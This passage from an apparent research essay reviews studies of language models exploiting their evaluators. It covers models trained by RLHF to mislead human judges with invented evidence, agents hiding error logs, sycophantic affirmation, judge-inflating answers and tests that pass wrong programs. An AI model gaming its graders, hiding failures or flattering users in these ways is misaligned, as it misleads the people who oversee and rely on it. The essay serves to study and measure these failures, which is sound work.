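| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false-positive rate, measured only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, judges accepted about 60% more wrong outputs in both cases. After training with the task-specific reward model, their verdicts on questions with two possible answers were less accurate than random guessing.

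Each false-positive rate comes from about 100 problems. If one person judged each output, the margin of error on the increase is around 13 points, so it is fairly clear that the rate rose, but not by how much. Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Judges used the full three minutes with both versions of the question-answering model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

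### What made the wrong answers convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. When asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The judge agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its error. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler.

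The programming model learned to pass the kind of test that people write. Its incorrect programs often passed all of a judge's three to five tests, even though training had never used those tests. The original model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test. In one case, the judge caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the mistake in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. They contained fewer of the obvious slips that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

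When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the false-positive rate increased much less. The flawed rewards therefore seem to have caused most of the effect. The researchers call the behaviour "unintended sophistry" because they had not set out to produce it.

### Problems in the training setup

It is disputed whether the setup was as ordinary as that name suggests. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), first posted on the forum LessWrong, examined the code and found two serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward models scored each answer and its argument without seeing the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The software also cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened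 passages and rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question.

A policy in that position can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. But the policy could apparently learn something about correctness, since accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly.

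Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They found no sign of reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't become accurate, but the small decline in the original experiment must also have depended on the older model or the prompts.

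The corrected experiment also had no human judges, so it shows that training can make a model more accurate, but the remaining wrong answers might still be more convincing than before. Suppose people accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. Users would be misled less often, even though the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

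The programming result is less affected. The software cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward was also designed to imitate how people had checked programs in the pilot study, by checking only the two easiest tests.

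Wen and colleagues replied that the missing passages were part of the design. They argued that real judges can't check a long article in the time available, and that other studies of weak supervision had also withheld the text. They added that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software, and that they had never told the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that judges in the earlier studies had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

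Nobody disputes that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The dispute is over how often ordinary training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that we can learn much from the experiment about standard training on paid annotators' judgements.

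### When raters can't see everything

A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of a common problem. Raters seldom see everything an agent did, or have time to check it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training favours in that situation. In their model, a rater sees some evidence o(s) of what happened, s, and forms a belief B about the events that could have produced it. The rater then values the outcome at its average under that belief:

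$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\left[\,G(s')\,\right]$$

Here G is the true value. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF finds the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not be the one with the highest average G.

In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second package. The rater reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed second installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose the rater who sees this log considers a hidden failure and no attempt equally likely.

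| What happened | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | 11 | 11 |
| The second failed, with the error shown | −4 | −4 |
| The second failed, with the error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the first | 1 | −2 |

If the second installation works half the time, an agent that shows errors both earns and appears to earn 3.5 on average. An agent that hides them earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5, so training favours hiding. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overestimates it more. With these values, training would favour showing errors only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

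A suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best choice is to stop after the first package, which is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values an open attempt at the second package at −2.5, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail. This is *overjustification*, where the agent gives up real value so that the rater doesn't underestimate it. In another example, the agent fills the log with details that the rater doesn't want to read, to prove that it did the work.

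Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same evidence, and RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the rater's beliefs don't adjust to the policy. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would take that into account, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear on average.

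Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four simulated tests, a reward model given the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. In the other test, the rater's choices fit several sets of values, so even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs couldn't identify the right one. Real raters' beliefs would also be much harder to specify.

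*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar in a simulated shop. A buyer who sees only the prices asks an assistant for a product with a particular feature. The assistant may have information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way. The researchers compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after RLHF aimed at the buyer's immediate satisfaction.

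| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, then when the assistant claimed the feature before training, it knew the product had it 73% of the time. After training, it knew this only 39% of the time, slightly above the 33% a buyer could assume without asking. The model seems to have kept track of the facts, since its answers to multiple-choice questions, which the researchers used to estimate its beliefs, changed less than its claims did. A language model classified the claims and no person judged them, so the study measures how misleading the assistant became but not how many buyers it would fool.

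### Models that side with the user

Raters can also see everything relevant and still prefer the worse answer, particularly when it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 widely used models with people, then tested how people respond to affirmation.

On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, though every poster had been judged to have done so. In a set of statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47% of the actions. The study's headline figure is that models affirmed users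 49% more often than people did. This is about the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it probably means percentage points.

In three experiments, 2,405 people either imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had judged the poster wrong, or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who received affirming replies became more convinced that they were right, by 1 to 2 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. Some described affirming models as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

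In the imagined dilemmas, the higher ratings look like a blind spot, because other people had agreed that the user was wrong. In the live chats, nobody had established who was right, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. Either way, a developer who trained on such ratings would reward affirmation.

We can't conclude from the gap between models and people that training on ratings caused it. All 11 models were finished products, and they could have learned a supportive manner from internet text or from the written examples used in earlier training. The people also had a different task, since Reddit commenters judge posters in public, while a chatbot replies to the person who asked. The researchers chose posts where the forum had condemned the poster, which fixed the human rate of affirmation at zero. A second group of people would probably have sided with some of these posters,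 although Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held with other human baselines.

This comparison would look the same whether feedback training had raised a model's rate of affirmation from 45% to 51% or from 5% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues think that optimizing for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. That is plausible, given the GPT-4o episode and the fact that some reward models favor agreement. To test it, researchers would need to compare a model's answers to the same posts before and after feedback training, and compare both with answers from a copy trained for equally long on a reward that ignores whether the answer takes the user's side.

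## Which property does the most work, and how do human producers compare?

Several common methods optimize against an evaluator but lack one or more of the five properties. If such a method still exploits its evaluator, the missing property can't be necessary, although it may make the search faster or broader. The comparison is rough because the methods also differ in other ways.

### Picking the best of many answers

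Best-of-N sampling changes no weights and assigns no credit. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generate multiple answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. As the number of answers per problem grew, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

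Most of the loss on the mathematics problems seems to have come from unusual answers. The researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted points from any answer whose features it predicted poorly. With this correction, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%.

Gao and colleagues ran both best-of-N and PPO in their gold-model experiments. PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, but the two methods had fairly similar gold scores at equal proxy scores. The loss in gold score therefore depended more on how far they raised the proxy score than on which method they used. PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to achieve the same early improvement in gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

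Training can find exploits that are too rare for best-of-N selection to find in practice. An exploit that appears in 1 in 10,000 answers has a 5% chance of appearing among 512 answers and an even chance among about 6,900. If an exploit needs four steps, each with a 1% chance, an even chance takes about 69 million answers, and best-of-N has to repeat the search for every prompt. In training, the policy can learn the steps one at a time if each earns some reward, and it can then use the exploit in a single answer.

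A search can also build on its successes without assigning credit to each token. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and an evaluator scores them to determine which versions to develop further. The system sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions. For example, it could exploit a checker meant to confirm that a function was positive everywhere but which tested only a finite set of points.

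Selection and training also respond differently to an evaluator's random errors. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same faulty checkers for both. A 1-billion-parameter model solved 20.9% of mathematics problems with one attempt, and 77.2% when a perfect checker picked from 32 attempts. When the checker gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, selection reached only 53.1%, losing 43% of its gain. Training with the same error rate showed no measurable loss in two runs.

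Hard problems explain much of the difference. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 32 attempts contain about 1.6 right answers and 30.4 wrong ones. The faulty checker passes about 1.4 of the right answers and 3.0 of the wrong ones, so an answer picked from those it passes is right only about a third of the time. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so the random errors mostly cancel. A checker that looked only at an answer's format harmed training much more than random errors did. With that checker, training kept 16–30% of its gain and selection kept almost none.

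### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers. It takes each comparison, with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, and adjusts the policy to reduce the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \ln\frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

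The expression inside σ serves as the difference in scores. If the policy makes w twice as probable as before and l half as probable, the difference at β = 0.1 is 0.14, which corresponds to raters choosing w 53% of the time. If raters choose w 73% of the time, the difference has to be 1, so the policy must multiply the odds of w over l by about 22,000. At its optimum, DPO therefore amplifies a preference as strongly as ordinary RLHF with the same β.

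Length was one of the first biases researchers noticed in DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long on average, far longer than most of the answers it had learned from. A smaller β made them longer still. Adding a length penalty to the objective kept answers close to their original length, with little or no loss of quality as judged by GPT-4.

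*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's attempt to build an assistant for its own staff, first with DPO and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. DPO lengthened an 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian chat benchmark, and choosing more pairs with a shorter preferred answer hardly helped. Switching to GRPO with only a reward model's score made the problem worse, because the model began to ask itself extra questions and answer them. DPO had exaggerated a difference in length already present in its data, whereas GRPO seems to have produced a new way of lengthening answers. With a length penalty and a KL weight ten times larger, GRPO's answers averaged 1,220 tokens and scored slightly better than DPO's.

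DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that it shortened them from 1,254 to 921 tokens with one starting model and from 580 to 533 with another. In Qian's *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a language model judged pairs of short Chinese essays and chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs. DPO on 240 of these pairs cut the median length from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

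A large bias therefore doesn't require much feedback. With 240 comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 points, and the judge's bias was 18 points. Matching the lengths in each pair to within 30 characters didn't solve the problem either. The median length was still only 121 characters, which Qian attributes to the judge's preference for colloquial writing, since colloquial essays tend to be short.

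Training can evidently amplify a feature that the comparisons already contain without fresh sampling or a separate reward model. Fresh sampling seems to speed this up, though, since DPO picked up a planted formatting bias sooner when it kept sampling new answers than when it used a fixed set.

### Checks without raters

An automatic check can't pass on raters' quirks, but its author may have made it test too little. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the check covered only the last pair. A wrong answer that ended with the right pair therefore earned the same reward as a correct one.

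Such a check doesn't reward wrong answers more than correct ones. But updates tend to strengthen whichever passing answers the model produces more often, so wrong answers that start out more common can displace the correct ones.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter in real programming tasks. Zhang trained two sets of 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 250 Python problems. One set was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 additional tests per problem. The original tests passed many wrong programs, which inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points. Zhang audited the programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that about 48% had genuine errors. Yet after 400 training steps, the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new problems,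 and the share of wrongly rewarded programs had not grown.

The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors rather than teaching the models to exploit the tests. The frequency argument may explain why these errors didn't spread. Checking only the last pair creates one shortcut that works on every prompt, but a wrong program that passes three tests usually works on only one problem, so training can't turn it into a general habit. Larger models or longer runs might find more general shortcuts, which this experiment wouldn't have detected.

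### Ranking the properties

Exploitation can occur without credit assignment, fresh sampling, a reward model or a large volume of feedback. The role of the optimizer's lack of norms is harder to test because all these methods favour a high score regardless of how an answer earned it. A selection rule that rejected undeserved points would have to detect them, so it would not share the evaluator's blind spot.

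The search depends on this indifference, but best-of-N is just as indifferent, so indifference can't explain why training goes further. Fresh sampling combined with credit assignment probably extends the search the most, because each round starts from what the last one found. Volume matters mainly for small biases, and a reward model mainly for questions that no program can check. None of these studies removed the properties one at a time from the same system, so this ranking is a judgement based on separate experiments.

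### Four sources of reward

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the theory of Approval Reward, argued in 2026 that each way of training a language model tends to produce its own kind of misbehaviour.

| What training rewards or imitates | Typical misbehaviour | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Any human vice in the text | The Bing chatbot of 2023, which grew jealous and urged a journalist to leave his wife |
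| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| An automatic check | Doing whatever satisfies the check, however ruthless | Agents that hacked outside systems |
| Another model's approval | Overselling work and hiding problems when the judge is easy to fool | Models that make poor work look finished |

One reader objected that the last three are a single problem with three different measures, because in each case training exploits differences between what an evaluator rewards and what developers want. Only imitation is different, because it has no evaluator to exploit. Another reader pointed out that human graders and model graders often work from the same written criteria. Byrnes agreed that one could group them, but argued that the tricks that work on people only partly overlap with those that work on models.

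The classification can still help developers predict what an exploit will look like, even though the objection is right about the mechanism. Tsymboi and colleagues trained three copies of one model with different rewards, and each copy developed a problem that needed a different fix. The copy rewarded by a reward model wrote too much. The copy rewarded by programs that checked formal instructions wrote almost empty answers that met every requirement. The copy rewarded for making exactly the right call to a software tool learned to make a call in doubtful cases.

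Another model's approval can be a very poor guide to correctness, even when that model is capable. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, even though all three had to agree. Here too, training wasn't necessary, since the same inflation appeared under best-of-N selection alone.

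The categories can also overlap. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an automatic check that included a language model as a judge. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it pass failed attempts. Adding a style check stopped this.

Evaluators' mistakes can still affect imitation if developers use an evaluator to choose the examples. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 programming attempts from a set that had served as training examples for another model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation that the task described. A model that imitates such examples can learn an exploit without receiving a reward.

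Byrnes predicts that a model trained with both automatic checks and model judges will detect which one is grading it and misbehave accordingly. The first reader predicted that when both grade the same task, training will penalise crude tricks that a judge would notice and persuasive answers that fail the tests. The remaining bad behaviour would pass the tests and sound reasonable but still not do the job. Developers could compare the two predictions by examining failures on tasks with both kinds of grading.

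### Writers, sellers and students

People who produce things for an audience also learn what their evaluators overrate, but usually from much less feedback. A writer who gets 20 judgements a week would need nine years to detect that evaluators favour one option 51% of the time, but a market trader who serves 100 customers a day would get as many judgements in about three months.

Human producers also find it harder to tell which of their choices affected the result. A student gets one mark for a whole essay, and a shopkeeper's sales depend on the weather as well as the window display. Neither can repeat the same attempt with only one detail changed. But people often get comments as well as scores. A comment such as "too many adverbs" can single out one explanation from a thousand, which is about 10 bits of information, while the result of comparing two outputs gives at most one bit.

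People explore more narrowly than a random sampler, because they rarely try things that seem pointless. No student would hand in an essay that repeated one word, so a marker who happened to reward such essays would never find out. But a student can think of submitting a previous year's prizewinning essay, which random changes to an honest draft would almost never produce.

Restraint also slows people down. In the lying experiments, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained. Competition can offset some of this restraint, since a seller who refuses to use a misleading label may lose customers to one who uses it. The label can then spread through a trade even if no seller abandons a principle. A trade over several decades may therefore resemble a training run more closely than any one person does.

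People have three advantages that basic reinforcement learning lacks. First, they can form a theory of an evaluator from very few cases. A student who disagrees with the teacher in two essays and gets low marks for both may decide to agree in the third. Two low marks are weak evidence by themselves, but the student already knows a lot about teachers.

People also copy one another. Once one seller discovers that prices ending in 99 work, the others don't need to repeat the experiment.

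Human writers can also ask evaluators what they want. Qian's first successful training run used 89 comparisons and took four and a half minutes on a graphics processor, but a writer could have asked the judge, "Do you want it less formal?" Asking works less well for blind spots, because evaluators often can't describe a bias they don't know they have. Someone who thinks they judge essays on their arguments won't say that they give extra marks for length.

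Newer models also have some of these advantages. The o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour after reading documents about what a grader wanted, and agents copied teammates whose cheating had been accepted.

### Testing headlines on a large audience

Firms that test headlines or web pages on their visitors fall between a lone writer and a training run. People write the alternatives, software shows them to visitors at random, and the firm keeps whichever does best. The firm gets a lot of feedback and fair comparisons, but people still choose what to try and can refuse to run a headline they consider misleading.

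The news site Upworthy tested its headlines this way. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of Upworthy's experiments, which covered about 105,000 versions of stories, 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. A site that keeps the most-clicked headlines may therefore come to favour negative ones, whether or not readers are glad they clicked.

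Upworthy's individual tests were too small to reveal this pattern. On average, each version got about 3,500 views and 1.5% of viewers clicked. A 2.3% increase in that click rate is only 0.035 percentage points, and a test of two headlines would need about 1.9 million views of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers found the effect by combining thousands of experiments. Editors can do the same if they think to look for it, but training combines evidence across prompts automatically because every prompt updates the same weights.

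Firms can also use large audiences to choose between AI models. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena. Lambert says the ranking came from an experimental version tuned for the site's voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model Meta released ranked far lower. People decided to enter a special version, but they used training to help exploit voters' tastes.

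### Is training faster than people?

The claim that training finds blind spots faster than people do is an inference from measurements of training, estimates of how much feedback people get, and reasoning about how each learns. None of the experiments above gave people and a training algorithm the same evaluator and compared how quickly they exploited it.

"Faster" can also refer to either the time taken or the number of judgements needed. Training can process more judgements in an hour than a person receives in a year, but a person may need fewer of them to find a flaw, especially one with a familiar explanation. If judgements are expensive, as they are when experts provide them, the number needed may matter more than the time.

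A direct experiment could start with an evaluator that has, say, 20 planted flaws. Some should be easy to guess, such as a preference for flattery, and others arbitrary, such as extra points for answers with an odd number of sentences. Some should apply to every prompt and others to only a few. The experimenters would also need a separate measure of true quality, hidden from both the people and the algorithms.

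People and algorithms would then start from the same drafts, receive the same scores and try to raise them. One group of people would work alone, a second could see one another's best answers, and a third could question the evaluator. The algorithms should include best-of-N, DPO, GRPO and an AI agent that can reason about the evaluator. The experimenters would record how many judgements and hours it took for half of each participant's answers to exploit a given flaw.

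Paying people according to their scores would give them a reason to search for flaws, but some might notice a flaw and decline to use it. The experimenters should therefore ask participants privately what they noticed, to distinguish those who had not yet found a flaw from those who chose not to use it. If 30% of one group and 60% of another find a given flaw, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time.
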